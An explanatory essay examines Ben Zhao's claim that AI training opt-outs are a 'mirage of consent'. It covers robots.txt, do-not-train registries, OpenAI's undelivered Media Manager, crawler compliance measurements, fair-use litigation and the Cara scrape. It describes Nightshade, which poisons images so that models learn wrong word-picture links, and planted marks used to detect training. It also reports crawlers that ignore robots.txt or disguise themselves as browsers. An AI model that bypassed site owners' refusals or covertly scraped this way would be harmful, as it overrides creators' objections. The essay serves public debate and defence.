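# Ben Zhao's critique of AI training opt-outs and industry claims of consent

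## What does Ben Zhao object to in AI training opt-outs?

An AI training opt-out allows a developer to train AI models on a published work unless the work's owner objects, whereas an opt-in requires the owner's agreement first. Several AI companies offer opt-outs to artists, writers and publishers. Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, has argued since 2023 that these schemes give creators no real control, and has called them a "mirage of consent".

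Zhao and Heather Zheng lead the university's SAND Lab, which works on security and machine learning. According to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025), the lab came to the subject by accident. It had released Fawkes, a tool that alters photographs to defeat facial recognition, and in 2022 the Belgian illustrator Kim Van Deun wrote to ask whether Fawkes could protect paintings too. It could not, but Van Deun told the lab about an online town hall for artists that November, and Zhao joined. One of his first suggestions there was to track how much of an artist's work goes into a model, so that some of the profit could go back to the artist. The tools the lab went on to build were more combative. Glaze, released in March 2023, alters an image so that a model trained on it fails to copy the artist's style, and Nightshade, released in early 2024, alters it so that the model learns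 a wrong link between words and pictures.

### How pictures reach a model, and how an artist can object

Image generators learn from pictures that other people put on the web. A crawler, a program that automatically visits web pages and downloads their contents, collects image addresses and the text beside them. LAION-5B, the collection that Stability AI relied on, covered more than 5.8 billion images by the time of the town hall. LAION, the group behind it, has said it only indexes links and does not store the pictures.

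The developer then downloads the images and trains on them, and nobody has to contact the artists at any point in the process. In the usual method, software adds random noise to a picture, the model uses the caption to help estimate that noise, and the software adjusts the model to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the model can start from pure noise and produce a picture that fits a new caption. Captions often contain artists' names, so including a name in a prompt can make the model imitate that artist's style.

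There are four common ways to object. They differ in where the objection sits, and all of them need the developer's cooperation.

| Scheme | What the artist has to do | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt, a text file on a website that asks named crawlers to stay away from some or all pages | Get the right crawler names into the site's file | Program the crawler to read the file and obey it |
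| NoAI tag, a label in a web page's code asking that its content not go into AI training | Add the label, or use a host that adds it | Look for the label and leave the content out |
| Do-not-train registry, a central list of works or web addresses whose owners object | Find the registry and enter the works | Consult the list and remove the matches |
| A company's own form | Find each company's form and submit the works | Process the request and leave the works out |
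| Opt-in, for comparison | Nothing, unless the artist wants to agree | Find the owner, ask, and keep a record of the answer |

An opt-out leaves most of the work to the artist, who has to learn that the scheme exists and may have to repeat the objection for every site and company. An opt-in moves that work to the developer, who would have to trace the owners of several billion pictures, which would be slow and very expensive. That expense is the main practical argument for opt-outs.

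### Zhao's argument

According to the World Economic Forum's *What is Nightshade* (2023), some companies were already offering opt-outs by late 2023, but artists said these were not enough. Zhao agrees with the artists, and his reasons come from a handful of short statements that together contain five premises.

1. Developers are free to ignore an opt-out. In October 2023, in a statement that Ars Technica carried when the lab announced Nightshade, Zhao said that opt-out lists and do-not-crawl requests are optional and "rely on the conscience of AI companies". In a 2024 episode of *Big Brains*, a podcast from the University of Chicago, Zhao added that companies "literally do not have to respect their own opt-outs".
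2. Outsiders cannot check compliance. Zhao called the requests unverifiable in 2023, and said on the podcast that there is "no way technically to prove" that a given work went into a model.
3. What nobody can prove, nobody can enforce. An artist whose opt-out a company ignored would therefore have "no recourse".
4. The schemes reach only the companies that choose to offer them. Smaller firms outside the public eye, Zhao said on the podcast, need offer no opt-out at all and could scrape without anyone knowing.
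5. Developers have ignored opt-outs before. On Nightshade's website, which MediaNama (2024) quoted that January, the team wrote that opt-out lists "have been disregarded by model trainers in the past".

These premises mix three different claims: that the rules let companies ignore an opt-out, that companies do ignore it, and that nobody could tell if they did. None of these claims implies another. For example, even if every company honoured an opt-out scheme, the scheme would still be optional, and companies could later drop it.

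There is also some tension between the last two. The Nightshade team accused developers of past violations in the same passage where it wrote that violators "can not be identified with high confidence", which raises the question of how it knows the violations occurred. The two statements probably concern different stages. A website's logs can show that a crawler fetched a page that robots.txt disallowed, but outsiders can't see what a company later does with its copy. Still, the passage names no offender, so its accusation needs evidence from elsewhere, such as the measurements of crawlers that Zhao later helped to make.

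Whether opt-outs are optional also depends on local law. A 2019 European Union directive lets companies mine published works for data unless the owner has reserved the right, in machine-readable form for online works, so an opt-out there has legal force. In May 2024 OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool to let creators say whether it may train on their works. Fortune (2024) reported an outside view that the tool was a response to European law more than a courtesy. The first premise therefore holds far better for the United States than for Europe, though the problem of checking is the same in both.

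An opt-in rule would have the same problem, because a developer that secretly trained on unlicensed pictures would be just as hard to catch. In a dispute, however, an opt-in rule requires the developer to show a licence, whereas an opt-out rule requires the artist to show that they objected and that the developer used their work afterwards. The difficulty of proof is therefore a good argument for making developers disclose their training data under either rule, but a weaker one for preferring opt-in.

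Zhao does not seem to have revised any of this criticism. The abstract for a September 2026 talk in Chicago, on the page for IEEE's *Protecting Human Creators from Generative AI*, covers the lessons of building Glaze and Nightshade and researchers' duty to answer for how their results are used in practice. In an interview with Lovelace, in *Meet the computer scientist seeking to save human creativity*, Zhao discussed a newer project on detecting AI-generated music. Neither text contains a retraction.

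### Does silence amount to consent?

The phrase "mirage of consent" covers two complaints. The first is that an artist's refusal may have no effect, which is mostly what the five premises are about. The second is that artists do not agree to training merely by not refusing. This would still apply even if every opt-out were binding and every breach were discovered.

The painter Greg Rutkowski, whose clients include the makers of *Magic: The Gathering*, told the 2022 town hall that fans had contacted him about three months earlier to ask whether he knew that people were using his name as a prompt. He did not know, and an online search for his name then turned up AI-generated imitations. Even a perfectly functioning opt-out would have recorded no objection from Rutkowski before then, because he did not know his name was being used.

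Silence can express agreement when people know what is being proposed and how their silence will be read, and can object easily and with some effect. If a committee chair asks for objections under these conditions and hears none, the minutes can fairly record that the members agreed. An artist who has never heard of robots.txt or an opt-out registry doesn't meet even the first condition, so a developer can't validly infer consent from that artist's failure to object, even when acting in good faith.

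There are probably many such artists. Zhao made the point on the podcast about Glaze itself, saying that of the hundreds of thousands or perhaps millions of artists in the world, most "will not hear about this product". It would be surprising if a line in a website's configuration file were better known. (The remark cuts against Zhao's tools as well, since an artist who has never heard of Glaze gets no protection from it.)

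American class actions, like opt-outs, can bind people who do nothing. In a suit by authors against Anthropic over pirated books, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025) required a "rigorous notice process", with letters and emails to the author, publisher and copyright owner on each work's registration certificate. Even with such notice, the law does not treat silence as consent. It binds silent class members because they had a fair chance to leave and because a court supervises those who act for them, whereas the opt-outs in the table above involve no letter or court.

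It is harder to interpret the silence of artists who know about an opt-out but don't use it. Some may be content for developers to use their work. Others may lack the time, or may have concluded, as Zhao has, that objecting is pointless. An outsider can't tell these groups apart, so a low opt-out rate is poor evidence of willingness. If developers notified owners directly and gave them time to answer, silence would at some point become some evidence of willingness. But with billions of pictures whose owners are mostly unknown, notifying them would take nearly as much effort as asking permission.

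### The reply that permission was never needed

OpenAI denies that it needs consent, citing fair use, a doctrine of US copyright law that allows some uses of protected works without the owner's permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. In a January 2024 response to a lawsuit by The New York Times, OpenAI (2024) wrote that training on publicly available material is fair use and that it provides an opt-out "because it's the right thing to do". The company added that legal right "is less important to us than being good citizens".

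OpenAI has kept to this position. Its announcement of Media Manager, four months later, again paired the claim of fair use with a wish to contribute to a "social contract" for content. The Kluwer Copyright Blog (2024) detected in this wording an almost emotional sense that something was not right. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in September against a group of authors, goes through the four fair use factors in turn, and no part of its argument depends on the authors having agreed. *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, which OpenAI was still updating in late 2026, describes the company's crawler controls as ways for organisations to "express their preferences".

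If this is right, the charge of false consent is partly mistaken, because a company that says it needs no permission is not claiming silence as permission, and a preference is weaker than a veto. But the defence concedes Zhao's first premise outright, since whoever offers a courtesy can withdraw it. It also makes it hard for OpenAI to present an opt-out as control over one's work, and "social contract" is an odd name for an arrangement in which one side sets all the terms. I think the accurate complaint against OpenAI is therefore narrower than Zhao's phrase suggests. It is that the company offers a choice it does not regard as binding. Whether OpenAI ought to ask artists first is a moral question, which a finding of fair use would not settle.

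Williams (2026) reported in November, in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, that US courts have yet to decide whether companies may train on copyrighted work. Two federal trial judges in California found in 2025 that training language models on books was highly transformative, which favours fair use. In the same litigation as OpenAI's brief, the United States (2026) warned that misunderstanding fair use would hold back creative and scientific progress.

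By contrast, an appeals court on September 29, 2026 rejected the fair-use defence of Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal research tool on Thomson Reuters's editorial work. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, a rightsholders' group, Madigan (2026) argued in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the court's reasoning also threatens generative AI. The ruling applies imperfectly to generative AI because Ross's tool answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions and did not compose new text, according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

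A court ruling on fair use would not justify treating an artist's silence as consent, whichever way it went. If training is fair use, developers do not legally need consent. If it is not, they need licences, and an artist's failure to fill in an opt-out form is unlikely to count as one.

### Zhao's stake in the dispute

Zhao takes part in this argument as well as analyzing it. Glaze and Nightshade are the lab's alternative to opt-outs, and although they are free, they become more appealing if opt-outs fail. Zhao has also worked for new legislation, and testified before the Illinois legislature in November 2023. In The Week's *Nightshade*, Zhao described the aim: "The real issue here is about consent, is about compensation."

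ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties in Andersen v. Stability AI fight* (2025) lists four lawsuits in which Zhao serves as an expert: Andersen v. Stability AI, Bartz v. Anthropic, Authors Guild v. OpenAI and Alter v. OpenAI. In Andersen, Zhao is the expert for the artists suing the makers of image generators. In Bartz, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* cites Zhao's declaration for the authors on Anthropic's downloads from pirate libraries. OpenAI filed its September 2026 brief in Authors Guild v. OpenAI.

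The defendants in Andersen objected to showing Zhao their source code and other highly confidential material. Magistrate Judge Lisa Cisneros agreed with them in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendants’ Request Regarding Disclosure to Dr. Zhao* (2025). She found that Zhao was "in functional competition" with the companies because his lab's tools make their models less reliable, and she thought other experts could do the work. She did not suggest that he would misuse the material on purpose. Judge William Orrick upheld her decision that August in the same court's *Order Denying Relief from Pretrial Order of Magistrate Judge* (2025), and added that Zhao could still testify.

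These interests matter more for some of Zhao's premises than for others. Anyone can confirm that robots.txt is only a request, which a crawler can ignore. Readers have to trust Zhao more when he says that developers have disregarded opt-outs and that no technique can prove it, so those claims most need outside evidence.

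## Can artists use robots.txt, and do AI crawlers obey it?

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examines whether artists are able to use robots.txt and uses server logs to check whether AI crawlers obey it. Zhao is one of the six authors, so the study is not independent evidence, although some of its results go against his position.

A robots.txt file can be as short as this:

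```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ChatGPT-User
Disallow: /
```

The top two lines name OpenAI crawlers. GPTBot is an AI data crawler, which collects training material, and ChatGPT-User is an AI assistant crawler, which fetches pages when a chatbot user's request requires them. The slash stands for every page on the site. A compliant crawler downloads this file first and, if its name is listed, downloads nothing else. A crawler that ignored the file could still download the pages.

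This file also does nothing about crawlers it doesn't name, so the owner has to know what each company calls its crawlers and add new names as they appear. An asterisk in place of a name covers every crawler, but that includes the ones that put the site into search results.

Large publishers have staff to manage robots.txt. Liu and colleagues tracked 40,455 popular sites from October 2022 to October 2024. After OpenAI announced its crawlers' names in 2023, the share that barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site rose to 12–14% among the largest sites and 8–10% among the rest. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, found that almost 21% of the top 1,000 sites had rules for GPTBot in July 2025. In Liu and colleagues' sample, 484 sites dropped their restrictions on GPTBot, and many of those belonged to publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI. These publishers could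 use a refusal to bargain, which a single illustrator can rarely do.

### What artists know and what their hosts allow

Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists who post their work online, two thirds of whom considered themselves professionals. Of the respondents, 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Thirty-eight had heard of it and had a personal website, but 27 of them had not used it there, most often because they didn't know how. Nine of the 38 had no control over the file.

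The sample was not typical of artists. The researchers recruited through artists' social circles and professional networks, and 71% of the 169 respondents who had taken steps against AI used Glaze. Those roughly 120 people made up well over half of the whole sample, whereas Zhao expects most artists never to hear of Glaze. Artists in general are therefore probably even less familiar with robots.txt than the survey suggests. The answers about attitudes are less reliable for the same reason. Over 97% said they would want a tool that blocked AI crawlers, but many of them already belonged to circles where people worry about this.

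Among the artists who were new to robots.txt, 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it. But they had just read an explanation of robots.txt in the questionnaire, which ended with a warning that some companies "may ignore it entirely if they choose to", so their doubts may partly repeat that warning. In any case, artists' opinions of AI companies are not evidence of what the companies' crawlers do.

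The researchers also examined 1,182 personal websites from the member directories of two American artists' associations. Most of these artists rely on a commercial host. Among the eight most common hosting plans, only the paid version of Wix let customers edit robots.txt, and none of the artists on that plan had done so.

Squarespace offered a much easier option, a single switch for refusing AI crawlers, but only 49 of its 293 artists (17%) had turned it on. The switch just added ten crawler names to robots.txt, although Squarespace told customers that with it on, "your site won't be scanned to train AI models". The list included GPTBot but not ByteDance's Bytespider or Anthropic's ClaudeBot, both of which collect training data.

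Liu and colleagues contrast the 17% with the 75% of newcomers in the survey who said they would probably adopt robots.txt. The two figures describe different people, and people often don't do what they say they will, so the gap only roughly measures how many artists want to refuse and haven't. Still, Zhao is right that robots.txt gives most artists little practical control. The website data also support this, and they don't depend on who answered a survey.

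### What the crawlers did

To test whether AI crawlers obey robots.txt, the researchers built two small websites with text, images and links. One site's robots.txt used an asterisk to bar all crawlers, and the other's barred AI crawlers by name. The researchers linked to both sites from their own pages and waited for crawlers from September 2024 to March 2025.

Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted, and seven of them obeyed robots.txt. Bytespider downloaded the file and then ignored it. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading it. The researchers could not explain that visit, since none of them had asked ChatGPT to make it.

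Five of the nine crawlers collect training data, and of these only Bytespider disobeyed robots.txt. Its operator, ByteDance, had not promised to obey, so the test found no training crawler breaking a stated commitment. But another twelve crawlers on the researchers' list never visited during the test, so it can't show how they would have behaved.

In November 2024 the researchers also prompted AI assistants to fetch pages from the sites. OpenAI's and Meta's assistants read robots.txt and obeyed it. But of the 23 separate crawlers used by other firms' apps in ChatGPT's store, 20 never requested robots.txt, and only one read and obeyed it.

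These apps fit Zhao's warning about smaller firms that get little public attention. But fetching a page to answer one person's question is not collecting training data, although the page could later be used for training if the company trains on its users' chats. The result is strong evidence that robots.txt often fails, but much weaker evidence that developers train on work whose owners have refused.

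The study only partly supports what Zhao says about AI crawlers disobeying robots.txt. Companies can ignore the file, and ByteDance did, but the training crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta obeyed it.

### Later measurements

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025), a Duke University study, found much the same pattern on a busier site. The researchers used four versions of robots.txt on one university website, for two weeks each, ranging from almost no restrictions to a ban on nearly all crawlers. Emily Wenger, the corresponding author, also co-wrote the Glaze paper with Zhao, so this is not a fully independent check either. Under the ban, a crawler could properly request only robots.txt itself, so the researchers measured compliance as the share of its requests that went to that file. A score of 100% means that the crawler requested nothing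 else.

| Crawler | Main purpose | Liu and colleagues, 2024–25 | Kim and colleagues, 2025, under the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Training | Obeyed | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Training | Obeyed | 100% |
| Meta-ExternalAgent (Meta) | Training | Obeyed | No score |
| CCBot (Common Crawl) | Public archive often used for training | Obeyed | No score |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | Training | Disobeyed | 3% |
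| Amazonbot (Amazon) | AI search | Obeyed | 100% |
| Applebot (Apple) | AI search | Obeyed | 4% |
| OAI-SearchBot (OpenAI) | AI search | Obeyed | No score |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | AI search | Did not visit | 20% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Assistant | Obeyed when prompted | 100% |

The studies disagree about Applebot. The Duke file exempted Googlebot and several other search crawlers by name but barred Applebot only through the asterisk rule, so Applebot may have followed the exemption for search crawlers. This is a guess, but it shows how a crawler can score low because it interprets the file differently.

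Kim and colleagues conclude that crawlers comply less as the rules get stricter, which is true of the crawlers they observed as a whole but not of AI data crawlers. AI data crawlers' compliance averaged 35% when robots.txt left one section of the site open and 77% when it closed the whole site. GPTBot complied fully with the ban but kept to the open section in only 31% of its requests. It may have been using an old copy of the file, since some crawlers save robots.txt and don't check it again for a while. Either way, an artist who wants to keep a biography page open and close the gallery can be less confident that AI crawlers will comply than one who closes the whole site.

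The more alarming recent numbers come from TollBit, which sells content licensing and bot monitoring, so it stands to gain if publishers lose faith in robots.txt. TollBit (2025) reported that 3.3% of AI bots' requests bypassed robots.txt in the last quarter of 2024, and 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* reports that the figure was about 30% by late 2025, and 42% for ChatGPT-User.

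These totals mix training crawlers with assistants, and the mix was changing. TechRadar also reported that training crawls fell by around 15% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while visits from bots that look things up for chatbots rose by around 33%. If assistants disobey robots.txt more often than training crawlers do, the total would rise even if no individual crawler disobeyed more often than before. TollBit's figure for Europe in the first half of 2026, roughly 15%, covers only agents that fetch pages and leaves out training crawlers, according to PPC Land (2026). TollBit's numbers are therefore a poor guide to whether training crawlers have started to disobey.

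Assistants may have become less likely to obey robots.txt. ChatGPT-User respected the file when Liu and colleagues prompted it, and again at Duke, so a bypass rate of 42% suggests either a change in its behaviour or a different way of counting. Some companies openly exempt visits triggered by users. Meta and Perplexity both say that their user-triggered crawlers ignore robots.txt, and Google's policy is that the file does not apply to crawlers that users control. The exemption makes some sense when a person has asked to see a particular page, but much less if the company then keeps the page for training.

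### What a server log can't show

All these tests identify a crawler mainly by the name it gives, and a crawler can give any name. A company could quietly ignore robots.txt by disguising its crawler as an ordinary Chrome browser, and the researchers would not have counted it as an AI crawler. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) lists several AI browsers and developer tools that look human in site logs and can solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. At Duke, compliance with the ban was only 1% among headless browsers, which run without a visible window and are popular with scrapers. The logs don't show who those browsers were working for.

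A crawler that obeys robots.txt can also be mistaken for one that ignores it if an impostor uses its name. Kim and colleagues found signs that impostors may have been using the names of 18 well-known crawlers, including GPTBot and ClaudeBot, though they counted few suspicious requests for most of them.

Even if every crawler obeyed robots.txt, the file would affect only future visits. Site owners could not block GPTBot by name until OpenAI announced it in August 2023, and blocking it later does not remove copies that a company already holds. A developer can also train on a dataset that someone else has collected, without visiting the site.

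In August 2026, three people separately gathered such collections from Cara, a platform for artists who don't want AI companies to train on their work. Photographer Jingna Zhang launched it in 2023, and it has 1.5 million registered users, according to *Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats* (Nanda, 2026). Cara's pages carry NoAI tags, and its terms forbid unauthorised scraping.

林 (2026) reports in *作品進AI資料集後，創作者怎麼找* that around 12 million images appeared in a collection on August 13. Another scraper gathered about 9 million image addresses two days later, and a third collection on August 22 contained about 123,000 images along with users' names, locations and posts.

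PetaPixel's *Tech Bro Scrapes Anti-AI Photo App Cara, Then Gloats About It* (2026) reported that the person behind the August 13 collection, who goes by Heft, announced it on a Reddit forum for defenders of AI art. AsiaOne's *Singapore photographer devastated after 12 million images on anti-AI art platform scraped* (2026) quotes a description of it as a "fun project". Heft wrote that the collection cost ten dollars, according to PCWPlus' *Egy Reddit-felhasználó azt állítja, sikeresen ellopta a Cara teljes adatbázisát*, while Zhang told Nanda that it added a few thousand dollars to Cara's server bills. Heft later apologised and deleted the collection.

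The list of 9 million addresses stayed online. Its maker had never scraped a site before and used generative AI tools to do it. Hugging Face, the AI platform that hosts the list, said it contains only links to public works, not copies. This makes little difference to an opt-out, because a NoAI tag sits in the code of a web page, and a program that requests a picture directly from its address may never load that page.

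This shows how pictures can reach an AI developer whose own crawler has never visited the site and so has never encountered an opt-out. It does not show that an AI company disregarded Cara's tags, because the scrapers were individuals. Heft and Zhang are now working on Lantern, a tool to alert artists when their work appears in a newly published AI dataset. It is designed to check only public datasets, so it could not detect work that a company has collected privately.

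### Refusing to send the page

A website can actively block crawlers as well as ask them to stay away. The server, or a service in front of it, checks the visitor's name, network address or behaviour and sends back an error or a puzzle instead of the page. Liu and colleagues estimated that at least 14% of the 10,000 most popular sites were blocking two of Anthropic's crawler names in October 2024. They also tested a one-click version from Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, and found that it blocked 17 AI crawler names, including Bytespider, which robots.txt had failed to stop.

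Blocking is less effective against scrapers that look like human visitors. According to PCWPlus, Zhang had built several anti-bot systems into Cara, but scrapers still got the pictures.

Blocking also can't separate two uses of the same crawler. Googlebot collects pages for both Google's search engine and its AI training, so a site that blocks it to avoid training also drops out of Google's search results. Few artists who depend on commissions could accept that. To stay in search and refuse training, a site has to add the name Google-Extended to robots.txt. No crawler uses this name. It is a request to Google, which still collects the page and decides what the request covers. Apple has a similar arrangement for Applebot. Even a site with good blocking therefore has to trust these companies to honor its request.

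### One painting in four places

Suppose an illustrator posts a painting on a personal Squarespace site, ArtStation and Instagram, and a fan copies it to a blog.

The illustrator can turn on the AI switch on the Squarespace site. Going by the tests above, this would keep GPTBot away but not Bytespider. It also wouldn't affect copies that crawlers took before the illustrator turned it on.

On ArtStation, the illustrator can't edit robots.txt. When Liu and colleagues checked, ArtStation's file barred no AI crawlers, although the site showed CAPTCHA-like challenges to automated visitors. In September 2026, Plunkett (2026) reported in *ArtStation Has New Owners* that the new owners are making protection against AI training the default. Foley (2026), in *ArtStation is taking action against AI art*, reported doubts among artists. A default is better than a hidden switch because it helps people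 who have never heard of opt-outs. But ArtStation still controls the setting, and a later owner could reverse it.

Meta controls Instagram's robots.txt and can use it to ask other companies' crawlers to keep out. But Meta already has the paintings posted there on its servers, so it doesn't need a crawler to train on them. PetaPixel names Meta's platforms among those that take users' data for their own benefit.

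The fan controls the copy on the blog, and the illustrator's settings don't apply to it. The illustrator may not know it exists. A crawler could obey every rule on both sites and still collect the lighthouse image from the blog.

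## What did company tools and registries deliver, and can a breach be proved?

OpenAI conceded in May 2024 that robots.txt could not deal with cases like the fan's blog. Its *Our approach to data and AI* (2024) calls crawler rules "incomplete solutions" because many creators do not control the sites where their work appears. The company's answer was Media Manager, which would attach the objection to the work itself.

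### Media Manager and the image form

Once creators had told OpenAI what they owned, the tool would look for those works among text, images, audio and video from many sources. OpenAI explained the next month, in a letter to the US Copyright Office titled *Summary of Ex Parte Meeting Regarding Copyright Office Artificial Intelligence Study* (2024), that the tool would recognise works by how people perceive them, because anyone can strip out a file's identifying data. If it worked well, it would find the fan's copy. OpenAI planned to launch it worldwide in early 2025 and was considering ways to exchange creators' choices with other AI companies.

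As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not seem to have released the tool. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025) cited a TechCrunch report in which a former employee said, "I don't remember anyone working on it." OpenAI's last update had come in August 2024, when a spokesperson said the tool was still in development.

One anonymous recollection is weak evidence that OpenAI never tried, and the task was hard. A lawyer told TechCrunch that even YouTube and TikTok struggle to identify copyrighted content. A matching program that accepts only near-identical images misses cropped or recoloured copies, while one that accepts looser matches removes other people's pictures. Somebody also has to determine who owns each work.

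Zhao does not appear to have commented publicly on Media Manager, but his general argument applies to it. OpenAI set its own deadline and could miss it without penalty. Even a finished tool would have run inside the company, where artists could not check the results. It would also have come too late for work that OpenAI had already used. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works*, quoted a musician who compared the offer to a burglar asking victims, after the burglary, to list what they would like to keep.

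Artists who wanted OpenAI to exclude particular pictures from training could still use a form that the company introduced with its image generator DALL-E 3 in autumn 2023. According to Bloomberg Law's *Dall-E 3 Is Stoking an Artist Revolt Against AI Scraping* (2023), the form required a copy and a description of each image. The concept artist Reid Southen estimated that completing it would take months. That is plausible for an artist with a long career, since a portfolio of 2,000 pictures would take about four working weeks at five minutes each.

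Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center called it "ridiculous" to make people hand over their work in order to keep it out of training. Companies have a technical reason to ask, since they can't search a dataset for a picture without something to compare it with. Media Manager would probably have needed reference copies too. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3 now available for paid ChatGPT accounts, artists can opt out* noted that the form also covered only future models. OpenAI would not tell Bloomberg how many people had completed it.

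### Spawning's registry

Spawning, a company founded in 2022 by Mat Dryhurst and the musician Holly Herndon, built a do-not-train registry that any developer could consult. Artists can find pictures through Spawning's search engine, Have I Been Trained, and add them to the registry. They can add pictures from other web pages with a browser extension, and website owners can register a whole domain.

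The registry records the web address of each image file because, according to Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping*, developers download images by address. A developer's program requests each file listed in a dataset such as LAION-5B directly, usually without reading the robots.txt of the site it came from. Spawning's software checks the addresses against the registry just before the download, so it can catch an objection that the artist made after someone else had compiled the dataset.

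The drawback is that the same painting needs a separate entry for each web address where it appears. Ed Newton-Rex, who founded Fairly Trained, a group that certifies models trained on licensed data, considers this a fatal flaw of opt-outs. In *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* (2024), he argues that creators cannot opt out "downstream copies" of their work. Spawning admits that it has no effective way to register an objection to every copy of an image.

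Its defence is that the likely alternative, a separate form for each developer, is worse. Creators would have to keep track of every form, and small developers would have no workable way to learn what creators wanted. This is a good argument for one registry over many forms, but a single registry doesn't help with copies or with developers who never consult it.

Stability AI agreed in December 2022 to honour the registry when training Stable Diffusion 3, according to VentureBeat's *Stability AI to honor artist opt-out requests for Stable Diffusion 3*. True Grit Texture Supply's *How To Protect Your Art From Big AI* also lists Hugging Face among the companies that agreed. By March 2023 the registry covered 80 million works, which The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data* put at about 3% of the images in the training set.

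Artists themselves had entered very few of these opt-out requests. Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023) reports that a little over 40,000, or roughly one in 2,000, came through Have I Been Trained. The rest came through platforms such as ArtStation and large rightholders such as Shutterstock. A registry therefore seems to reach many works only when a host opts out on its users' behalf, and the total is a poor measure of how many artists knew about the registry. Artists whose works were registered also could not confirm that Stability AI had skipped them, because the check happens in the developer's own download process.

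### A shared signal, and data from elsewhere

In October 2026 the largest AI companies returned to robots.txt. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic proposed a signal that covers every participating company at once:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

The top line looks like a crawler's name but stands for a purpose, so a site owner no longer has to keep up with new crawler names. Anthropic has begun to support it. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI promised to follow "in the coming months", called the effort voluntary and did not mention Media Manager. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that Google and Microsoft have also pledged support but Meta has not.

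The proposal has no official standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that develops internet standards. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, expects that adoption by four such large companies could make it the usual method anyway. That would be an improvement for people who run their own sites, but it wouldn't help an illustrator whose host controls the file.

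Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that works with publishers, called the signal "window dressing". According to Abu-Fadel, he complained that the companies have not promised to stop buying material from outside scrapers or using Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of the web.

Common Crawl's handling of objections makes this complaint more serious. Alex Reisner reported in *The Company Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers* (The Atlantic, November 2025) that Common Crawl had told publishers it was removing their articles when the articles were still in its archives. The search tool on its website returned no results for some of these publishers, although the archives still held their pages. Rich Skrenta, its executive director, told Reisner that the file format did not allow deletion. Common Crawl denied misleading publishers and said its crawler collects only publicly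 accessible pages.

Common Crawl's crawler obeyed robots.txt when Liu and colleagues tested it, so a site can probably keep new pages out of the archive, but asking for old ones to be removed may achieve nothing. Reisner could discover this because anyone can download the archive, whereas outsiders can't inspect an AI company's private training set.

### Can anyone prove that a model trained on a picture?

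On the University of Chicago podcast, Zhao said there is no technical way to prove a breach. The obvious method to try is membership inference, which tests from a model's behaviour whether a given item was in its training data.

Image generators learn by estimating the noise that software has added to a picture, so the tester gives the model the same task and measures its error. An unusually low error is a hint that the model trained on the picture. The tester chooses a threshold and counts every picture with an error below it as a match.

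But the error can be low for other reasons. A plain blue sky is easy for any model. To treat a match as proof, the tester has to know how often the method would produce one by mistake:

*False-positive rate = the probability that the error falls below the threshold, given that the developer trained the model without this picture.*

Measuring this directly would mean training the same model repeatedly without the picture, which requires the developer's dataset and a lot of money. Testers therefore look for pictures the developer certainly did not use, such as ones published after training ended. These are rarely a fair comparison because newer pictures differ in subject, fashion and file format. A test that separates the two groups may only be detecting their age. An artist's own later work has the same problem if their style has changed.

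Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr made this case in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024). Testing a whole portfolio does not solve the problem. At a known false-positive rate of 1%, a test of 1,000 pictures that were not used in training would wrongly flag about ten. If the rate is unknown, nobody can tell whether 50 matches are suspicious. False positives may also cluster, because whatever makes one picture easy for the model could do the same for others in the same style.

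So Zhao is right about ordinary pictures and ordinary membership inference. But Zhang and colleagues also identified kinds of evidence that avoid the problem, including a marker the artist plants in advance.

Suppose an illustrator creates 1,000 random, barely visible patterns, picks one at random, adds it to every picture on a website and keeps the other 999 private. Later, the illustrator measures how strongly a model responds to each pattern. If the developer never used the pictures, the published pattern is no more likely than any private one to produce a strong response. Ignoring ties, its chance of ranking among the top *k* of *N* patterns is exactly *k/N*, so its chance of coming first is one in 1,000. The random draw provides a fair comparison, which ordinary membership inference lacks.

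Zhao helped develop an earlier method of this kind. In *Data Isotopes for Data Provenance in DNNs* (2022), Wenger, Li, Zhao and Shmatikov added marks to some of the images in a category. A model trained on those images learned to associate the mark with the category. The researchers could then test for this association using only the model's answers to queries, by checking whether adding the mark to other images raised its confidence in the category. Judging by this research, which Zhao co-wrote two years before the podcast, his statement there was too broad.

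The method has limits that matter to artists. The researchers tested it on models that sort images into categories, but a commercial generator returns only finished pictures, which gives a tester less to measure. The developer's processing might also weaken the mark. Most importantly, the artist has to add the mark before anyone scrapes the picture, so it can't help with the billions of images developers already hold.

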